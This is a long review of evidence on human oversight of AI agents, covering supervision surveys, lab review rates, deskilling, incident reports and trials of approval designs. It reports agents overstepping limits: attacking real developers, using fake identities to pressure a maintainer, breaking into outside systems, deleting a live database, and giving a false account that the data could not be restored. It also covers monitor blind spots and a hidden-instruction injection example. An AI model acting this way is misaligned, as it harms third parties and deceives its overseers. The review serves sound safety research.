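These are people's descriptions of their own habits, and "often" can mean different things to different people. Some respondents also give high ratings to everything, which alone would make autonomy and careless approval appear correlated. Wu and colleagues looked for such answers and discarded many doubtful responses, including 251 completed too quickly, but they probably missed some. The respondents were also volunteers rather than a representative sample.

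The survey also suggests why people interrupt agents in Anthropic's data. Developers most often said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Since most interruptions are probably meant to get the work right, a rising rate is weak evidence of whether people stop dangerous actions.

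Developers found supervision tiring even though 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Most respondents (63%) rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. Two people may therefore supervise the same agent on the same kind of task very differently.

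That is consistent with *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which describes developers improvising rules of thumb for deciding what to check. Wu and colleagues also cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers sometimes took passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar code was correct and paid little attention to logs of the agent's actions. Passing tests are reasonable evidence of quality, but an agent seeking approval would also make sure the tests passed.

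### Who reviews AI work inside AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models also use agents on a much larger scale than any single programmer does. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about who checks this work. It defines "handoff" as the gradual delegation of AI research and development to agents, and divides it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

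Companies have gone furthest in delegating the work itself. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Between February and August 2026, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a main source for these figures, proposes that companies regularly publish how much of the work AI does and how well people oversee it.

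Automated monitors do most of the safety review. Anthropic's figures for its most-used internal platform imply roughly the following for a typical week.

| | Transcripts per week |
|---|---|
| Produced by agents (estimate) | 50–100 million |
| Flagged by automated monitors | About 100,000 |
| Reviewed by people | About 50 |

People at Anthropic thus read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, or one in every one to two million transcripts overall. Anthropic doesn't publish the overall rate, so Pistillo and colleagues calculated it from the company's statement that monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts. They also infer that between 1 and 10 in every 100,000 sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents went to further review.

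Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. The figures count only dedicated safety review, so they show that very little agent activity reaches a person whose job is to look for misbehaviour. Engineers also look at work they have asked for, and Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which suggests that people are still involved in the process.

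Reviewing a tiny share of transcripts could be enough if the monitors reliably picked out the worst cases. That depends on how many harmful transcripts the monitors miss or later filters discard. Companies have tested some of their monitors for such misses. But Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated the steps in which models summarise flagged transcripts and people review them, and OpenAI lists standards for its human reviewers as future work. The monitors also have gaps in coverage and may share blind spots with the models they monitor.

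The small number of reviewers would be a particular problem in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the review would take almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could speed up in a crisis, though nobody knows by how much.

Companies have delegated decisions less than any other part of the work. People still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues worry that these decisions will become a formality, because people who approve a proposal tend to accept whatever the people or agents preparing it suggest. They cite a recent trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have chosen that option anyway, so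 the figure doesn't show how much the agents swayed them.

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests monitors for AI companies, and they argue for new disclosure rules. Most of their numbers come from the companies, which choose what to publish and define their own measures, so outsiders can't yet compare companies or follow the trend with much confidence.

### Endoscopists working without AI again

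Approval statistics don't show whether the person could still do the job alone. The best-known field evidence on deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that began using AI at the end of 2021 to find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). After that, doctors at these centres did some examinations with the AI and some without it, depending on the date.

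The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

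The main alternative explanation for the drop is that something else changed at the same time. The date of each later examination determined whether it used AI, but the comparison between the periods before and after has no similar safeguard. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex.

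Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. Since AI usually raises detection in trials, a heavier workload or healthier patients may well have lowered both figures. Deskilling could still account for part of the drop. Three months seems a short time for experts to lose a skill, but it is long enough for them to get used to a system that points out possible growths and to search less carefully without it.

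If the effect is real, it supports Bainbridge's warning that people lose the skills they need to act as a backup. A coding company could run a similar check by having programmers review some commands without seeing the agent's explanation or auto mode's verdict.

### Conversations that may distort a person's judgement

People can keep their skills and still hand over their judgement to an AI. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's general chatbot. A model rated each one for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that the conversation will lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

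The model found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. In a sample of this size, the first rate amounts to more than 1,000 conversations in a single week. Milder cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. The rates were higher in personal matters such as relationships. For example, some users had Claude write an entire message to a partner and apparently sent it word for word.

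Users were more likely to rate a conversation well if it carried moderate or severe risk. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that users had acted on a value judgement or a script from Claude, but they stayed good when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. This is a reason for caution when training on user ratings, because ratings collected straight after an answer miss later regret, and some people never realise they have anything to regret.

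The study measures the potential for harm, not actual harm, because a model classified the text of each conversation and nobody interviewed the user or checked what happened next. A person who asks Claude to write a difficult message may be bad at writing and may agree with every word. Sharma and colleagues also found that risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this finding comes from conversations that users had chosen to rate. Individual users may have become more dependent, but the main rival explanation is that different people were using Claude, or that people were bringing it more personal problems.

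### Narrower conversations after model updates

In Qiu and colleagues' theory of lock-in, people and an AI repeat each other's beliefs. The researchers looked for signs of this loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a separate website. If newer models learn from people's messages and then influence what people write, the messages should become less varied, and each new version should speed up the decline.

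To measure variety, they extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. For any two concepts, they found the smallest branch that contains both. The diversity of a set of messages is then

*D* = 1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*,

where *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree, *B* is the number on that smallest branch, and the average covers all pairs. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair shares a branch of 1,000, then *T*/*B* is 1,000 and *D* is 0.5. Completely unrelated concepts give 1 and identical ones give 0. The main analysis covered only concepts to do with morality, politics or religion.

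Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5. The pattern around updates was more consistent, with the trend in diversity turning downwards at all three switches to a newer version for which there was enough data.

A second analysis followed the heaviest users and compared each person with themselves. On the main measure, which covered 181 people, diversity fell after each update by about 0.11 standard deviations of the unexplained variation. This small effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Diversity fell in all six versions of the analysis, but the decline was statistically significant in only two.

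The main rival explanation is that people use a new version for different things because it differs from the old one in more than having learned from recent human messages. It may write better code, for example, or refuse more questions about politics. The variety of people's messages would then change on the day of the switch even without a feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occur and regard the result as early evidence. The measure also captures what people write about, not what they believe, so two people with opposite views on abortion would add the same concept to the tree.

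### Telling deference from a reliable agent

If people are judging requests, they should approve dangerous ones far less often than safe ones. Measuring that gap requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

The records don't show what share of requests are dangerous, but the experiment with 1,053 testers allows a rough estimate. The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while real users refuse 3% of all requests. If real users were exactly as good as the testers at spotting danger, anywhere from zero to 22% of requests could be dangerous.

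A company could narrow this range by auditing a random sample of approved and refused requests. Reviewers would have enough time to work out what each command would have done, and they would not see the user's answer. The company could then estimate how often the agent proposes something harmful and how often people stop it. The sample would have to be large, or include extra requests of the riskier kinds, because serious harm is rare.

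Logs could also link approvals to later events, such as a programmer restoring a deleted branch the next day. Anthropic has done something similar for its own staff. It reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A fall in interventions is less worrying when results are improving. But the success rate measures whether the agent did the task, and an agent can succeed at a task and still cause damage that nobody notices. Response times would also help show whether people evaluated what they approved. Nobody can evaluate a long script in half a second, although a slow response may only mean that the person was away from the screen.

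AI companies own most of this data, but Anthropic has begun to let outsiders use some of it. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each chose their own questions and analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Researchers could use the same arrangement to study approvals if the records include what the user saw and what the command did.

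The most direct method is to plant harmful requests in real work and count how many people refuse. Pistillo and colleagues propose this for the people who review agents inside AI companies, including those who approve major decisions. US airport security already does something similar, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see how many they spot. Such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, but a poor score would be hard to dismiss. No AI company has yet published a score for its own reviewers.

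## What incident reports show

Usage records cover huge numbers of actions but rarely show which ones were harmful. An incident report starts from a harmful action and describes where a person was involved, what that person could see, and what, if anything, stopped the harm. Those facts are also relevant to the harder question of whether an approval step would have changed the outcome.

### A student who tested the code

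In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

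Nobody at AISI approved the agents' actions, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the runs as they happened. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving AISI's systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code, but Reuters (2026) found that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with, had spotted it and posted a warning. The agent used two accounts to argue in detail that he was wrong, and Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt himself. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it. He stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change.

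Two people had a part in catching the code. Demir found the problem, and the maintainer had the power to refuse the code. It is unknown whether the maintainer would have refused it without the warning.

This case already had an approval step, because the maintainer had to accept the change before it could enter the project. The maintainer worked for neither AISI nor Anthropic and had no stake in the agent's task. But the approval step protected only the project's code. The agent also sent harmful files directly to developers, who could have opened them without anyone else's approval. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

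AISI would probably have stopped the agent earlier if its staff had had to approve new accounts and messages to strangers. The exercise called for neither, so such requests would have been rare and easy to notice. Requiring approval for every command would have been much less promising, because people's attention fell in the experiments with long runs of requests.

### What an approver would have read

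An approver at AISI might have looked to the agent's reasoning for an explanation, but that reasoning was misleading. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent at one point stated in its reasoning that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was "genuinely real". The agent still later treated the developers as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of their work so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With about four or more, it usually said when asked separately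 that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the summary also contained an explicit order not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated and gave arguments that didn't support this. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the training process.

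The agent's reasons would therefore have been weak evidence about the target for an approver. Asking the agent directly whether anyone real would be harmed might have helped, but only if the agent had already seen enough evidence that the maintainer was real. A person could have looked up the maintainer instead.

### Runs that nobody was watching

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, with no human messages along the way. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

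| Model | What it did | How it treated its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
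| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then realised it wasn't and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Had been unable to abort the task |

An approval step might not have helped in the Mythos 5 case. The people running the test also thought the test was cut off from the internet, so an approver could have allowed the upload, believing it would not reach the internet. The approver would have needed separate evidence of where the connection led.

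In the Opus 4.7 incident, an approver who knew the intended target could have corrected the mistake. When Anthropic replayed parts of that incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In the early Opus 4.6 case, the model had no working way to give up. If it could have contacted a person, that person might have ended the run before it turned to other systems.

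The internal research model stopped its attack without human intervention, but Anthropic's replays suggest that this was lucky. In most replays from points in the same run, the model continued the attack.

Anthropic also tested whether its automated checks would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the check used in auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. That supports Anthropic's decision to hide an agent's explanations from the auto mode check. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, after it knew what the checks had to find.

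The incidents also show how hard it can be to tell misalignment from a mistake. In July, Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness were also to blame, and that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. It found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned exercise.

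### Users whose instructions didn't hold

Unlike the people in charge of those tests, who were absent while the agents worked, the software investor Jason Lemkin was talking to his agent throughout. In July 2025, he was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. By Lemkin's account, he had already declared a freeze on changes. After the deletion, the agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

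Lemkin supervised the agent by chatting with it, so he saw mainly what it wrote about its work. His vigilance didn't prevent the deletion, and the data survived only because an earlier version could be restored. A required approval prompt for commands that touched the live database would probably have changed the outcome, since any such command would have looked wrong during a freeze. But after days of routine requests, Lemkin might have clicked through it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects the data even when the user isn't paying attention.

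Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described a similar failure in February 2026. She had told an agent with access to her email to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on. Her instruction had apparently disappeared when the software compressed the agent's record of the conversation.

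Both users had asked for restraint, but only through instructions that the model could ignore or lose. As in the off-switch games, a veto is much more dependable if software outside the agent enforces it. Yue saw the harm as it happened and still lost messages, which shows that a person on the loop also needs a stop control within reach.

### A safety operator in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board said the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by a phone throughout the trip, failed to monitor the road. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce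 its force.

The operator could see the road, but the car gave no warning until a fraction of a second before the collision. Its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The car was moving too fast for the operator to approve individual actions, so the operator could only notice the danger and take over.

The Board also blamed Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, which left the operator as the main protection against the software's mistakes.

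This is very close to the job Bainbridge described in 1983. The human check failed in this crash partly because the operator was using a phone, and partly because Uber chose to depend on that check while hardly ever looking at how well it worked.

### The user and the outside reviewer

Demir and the Uber operator both needed to notice a danger in plain view. Demir succeeded where the operator failed, but he had chosen to look, could take his time and had not spent weeks watching the same agent behave well. He could also run the code himself instead of relying on the agent's description.

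A supervising user like Lemkin wants the job finished, sees it largely through the agent's messages and grows used to approving. An outside reviewer has less reason to give the agent the benefit of the doubt. But the user knows what the agent was asked to do and can stop it, whereas Demir could only post a warning and hope the maintainer would listen.

Outsiders also tend to notice incidents late. In another July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI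 recognised its agents' role, but only after the agents had broken in.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards in the company's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had a useful check but wasn't applying it to these agents. An organisation can arrange such checks in advance and appoint a reviewer with no stake in the task, so that detection doesn't depend on chance, such as a student happening to read the right page.

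### Why incidents can't be counted like experiments

A single well-documented case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. In Demir's case, a person resisted an agent that was actively arguing for a harmful change, a situation that none of the experiments on catching harmful actions tested. In the Tempe crash, a person whose only job was to watch still missed the danger.

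Published cases are a poor sample because people seldom report successes. A programmer who rejects an agent's bad command usually just carries on working. Failures that nobody notices don't get reported either. Suppose people stop 900 of 1,000 harmful actions, and 1% of those rescues and half of the failures become public. The record will contain 9 rescues and 50 failures, so people will seem to miss about 85% of harmful actions when they really miss 10%. If most failures go unnoticed and rescues are often reported because they make good stories, people will seem to miss fewer harmful actions than they do.

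Some failures may go unnoticed. Anthropic's incident with the early Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant records. After its own incident, AISI began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

Even a published total may be the wrong denominator. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Its later search covered about 481 million transcripts, including all seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the company added many records of other kinds of work. Neither rate is the chance that an agent will attack somebody when a test accidentally gives it internet access.

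AISI's figures look more like experimental results. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public. Some runs also had the wrong prompt, which made the task seem impossible within the rules. The figure comes from an unusual test and is weak evidence of harm in everyday use, for which usage records are a better guide.

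Järviniemi and colleagues turned an incident into an experiment by building 100 simulated variations of it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most 8% for the six other models. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% of samples or fewer, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that its tools were returning made-up results. These percentages compare models in one kind of situation, with no person supervising.

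Public incident databases add their own errors. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) wrongly attributes the agent's development to a British government lab. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the same events but dates their start to 26 July, a day later than AISI does. Anyone adding up entries from several databases could easily count one incident twice.

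Who investigates also matters. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the main accounts of their own incidents, although AISI and Anthropic have arranged independent reviews by METR. The National Transportation Safety Board had no stake in Uber's programme, and much of its report is about what the company's managers did and failed to do. An account focused on the model's behaviour can easily leave out the managers' role.

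## Trials of ways to make human oversight work better

The student who caught Mythos 5's malicious code had time to investigate, could run the code himself and had no reason to want it accepted. Organisations can try to give their overseers the same advantages. Mitchell and colleagues, who argued that supervising agents wears people out, also listed remedies. Some change what overseers see and when they see it, while others change overseers' schedules, training or incentives. The evidence for these remedies is uneven, and much of it predates agents.

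| Remedy | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments with AI advisers, with mixed results |
| Answering questions about a plan before accepting it | An experiment with AI-written plans |
| Letting software clear routine actions and asking people about the rest | Trials with real or simulated agents |
| Reviewing related actions as a batch | Design advice, plus a trial of checks partway through an agent's task |
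| Tracking review times and refusals | Research on decision aids and hospital alerts |
| Rotating overseers | Older research on people monitoring automation |
| Planting known errors | Use in airport security, and one-off experiments with agents |
| Using reviewers who gain nothing from approval | Arguments about incentives |
| Regularly working without AI | Signs that skills fade, but no test of the remedy itself |
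| Tracking whether overseers ask for evidence, or whether an agent's style changes as they tire | New proposals |

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people stop and think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

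In the best-known test with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. In one forcing design, people answered before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

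When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion and explanation right away agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using a forcing design. The first group found the right ingredient 8% of the time, and the forcing group 27%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. On a stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, agreement with wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

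The evidence here that people dislike these designs is weaker than is often claimed. Participants did find them more complex. They also rated them slightly lower on whether they would like to use the system often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), but this difference wasn't significant. More worrying for designers, people who liked a system better tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A company that picks its approval screen by user ratings could end up with one that makes bad advice easy to accept.

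Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the most help.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plan. The 214 participants were given five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI, and three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions,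 and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who had looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who had answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Participants nevertheless rated the what-if question as more helpful.

An adjusted analysis in the same paper found the opposite. The assumptions question was associated with less than half the odds of an accurate verdict compared with no question, and the order of task difficulty was also reversed. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, in which case the assumptions question did help. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for either question.

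Deciding first is harder when the AI is an agent, because the approver may not know there is a decision to make until the request arrives. A programmer could still write down beforehand what the agent may touch. People in Yan's study who wrote their own rules did something like this, and they stopped fewer unrequested actions than people who answered every request. But the rules seldom determined what happened. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in that group, people approved 133 when the assistant asked, and "allow" rules let through only 15. A rule such as "never delete anything on the shared server" would be a real decision made in advance, and software could enforce it even when the programmer was tired.

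### Plans, batches and checkpoints

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, so asking people about plans looks promising. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. People could correct the agent's plan, step in while the agent carried it out, or both.

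People's involvement fixed some poor plans and execution errors, which improved the results, though in some tasks people made the plan worse. It did not make their trust match whether the outcome was right, and He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled them. Taking part was also mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the exact inputs of a later command. For example, "delete the old branches" is a sensible plan, but the command that carries it out can do harm if it refers to the shared server. Approving the plan is therefore useful mainly for settling what the user wants, and something else has to check each command against that.

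Batch review is a compromise in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together, so the person can judge related actions as a whole. In the branch example, a single list of proposed deletions would make an unexpected server name easier to spot than 40 separate prompts would. But the agent has to hold back anything irreversible until the person has seen the batch, because reviewing the deletions afterward would not prevent them.

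How often to check is partly a question of time. Suppose a task has 30 steps of one minute each, the agent goes wrong on 5% of steps, and each check takes a minute. If a check finds an error, the agent redoes everything since the last check. With a check after every *k* steps, the expected time in minutes is

(30/*k*) × (*k* + 1) / 0.95^*k*.

Checking every step takes about 63 minutes, and checking every five steps takes about 47. Checking only at the end takes about 144 minutes, because the agent will probably have to repeat the whole task several times.

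*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off more realistically, based on observations of how people find and fix an agent's mistakes. In a test of the model's schedule of intermediate checks, 48 people tried both that schedule and checking only at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

This is a rare safeguard that people like and that also saves time. But the calculation treats every error as one the agent can fix by redoing the step. When a step can't be undone, the check has to come just before it, even if that doesn't fit the schedule.

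### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

A person can check carefully and still fail if everything on the screen comes from the agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

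The proposed screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action and its combined consequence, for example that the attachment contains material from raw invoices. A separate recorder supplies these facts by tracking what the agent did and where each file came from, without relying on the agent's description. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the rules.

Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four screens. The last column of the table applies their results to the worked example from the off-switch games, in which acting without asking is worth 1 and asking a perfect judge is worth 7.

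| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prompt | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 3.12 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 3.70 |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 4.18 |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 4.56 |

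Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts by consequence may have helped further. The adjusted result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Neither screen did well when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

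These results are encouraging, but the test was short and half the requests were unsafe, which gave people good reason to stay alert. A programmer who sees one dangerous request in a thousand might stop reading the consequence statement too. Hossain and colleagues' method also depends on the recorder, so anything it misses does not appear on the screen. In a separate test without people, the recorder detected 89% of 120 violations.

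The source of a display's evidence seems to matter. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested also reorganised a long log, but they wrote its notes from the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the display showed a green check mark. This may help explain why the display barely improved accuracy and left people more confident in the errors they missed. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them isn't a clean test of where the evidence should come from.

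### Who does the checking

Companies increasingly let software handle routine requests and leave the rest to people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's web agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to people who need to change a request or add information, instead of only letting them approve or reject it. These product descriptions show that the approach is popular, but they don't show whether it works.

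The trials partly support automated screening of agents' actions. Anthropic's automated check caught 89% of dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, far more than the testers did. In Yan's study, a model that cleared routine actions reduced the average time people spent on decisions from 142 to 120 seconds, but people didn't catch more of the problems that remained.

Developers can also improve automated checks quickly, which would be hard to do with a thousand human reviewers. When Apollo Research attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot, Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve it. On a set of attacks the company hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

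The people who handle the remaining cases still get tired. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between work with and without AI. They base the advice on rotation partly on a 1996 study of how the division of tasks affects people monitoring automated systems. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell during long sessions, which fits these recommendations, but a trial with agents would have to assign breaks at random to show that rest restores the catch rate. As Bainbridge's plant operators would have recognised, a drawback of rotation is that a newcomer doesn't know what the system has been doing.

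Another proposal is to choose an overseer who doesn't benefit from approving the agent's actions. Someone with a deadline has a reason to let the agent carry on, as does someone whose pay depends on volume, like the customer-service workers at Alibaba. An independent reviewer doesn't have that reason but usually knows less about the task, so the approval request should include the user's original instructions. People can also help by being available to the agent. In 2025, researchers found that simulated workplace agents took fewer harmful actions when they had a way to reach a responsive person.

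### Keeping the overseer's skills

To prevent deskilling, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The possible loss of skill measured in the Polish colonoscopy study is a reason to take this seriously, but the study didn't test a way to prevent it. A software company could do so by randomly assigning some programmers to work without the agent one day a week, then comparing how well they and the other programmers spot bad commands. The agent's owner would lose some output on those days, and nobody knows how much practice is enough.

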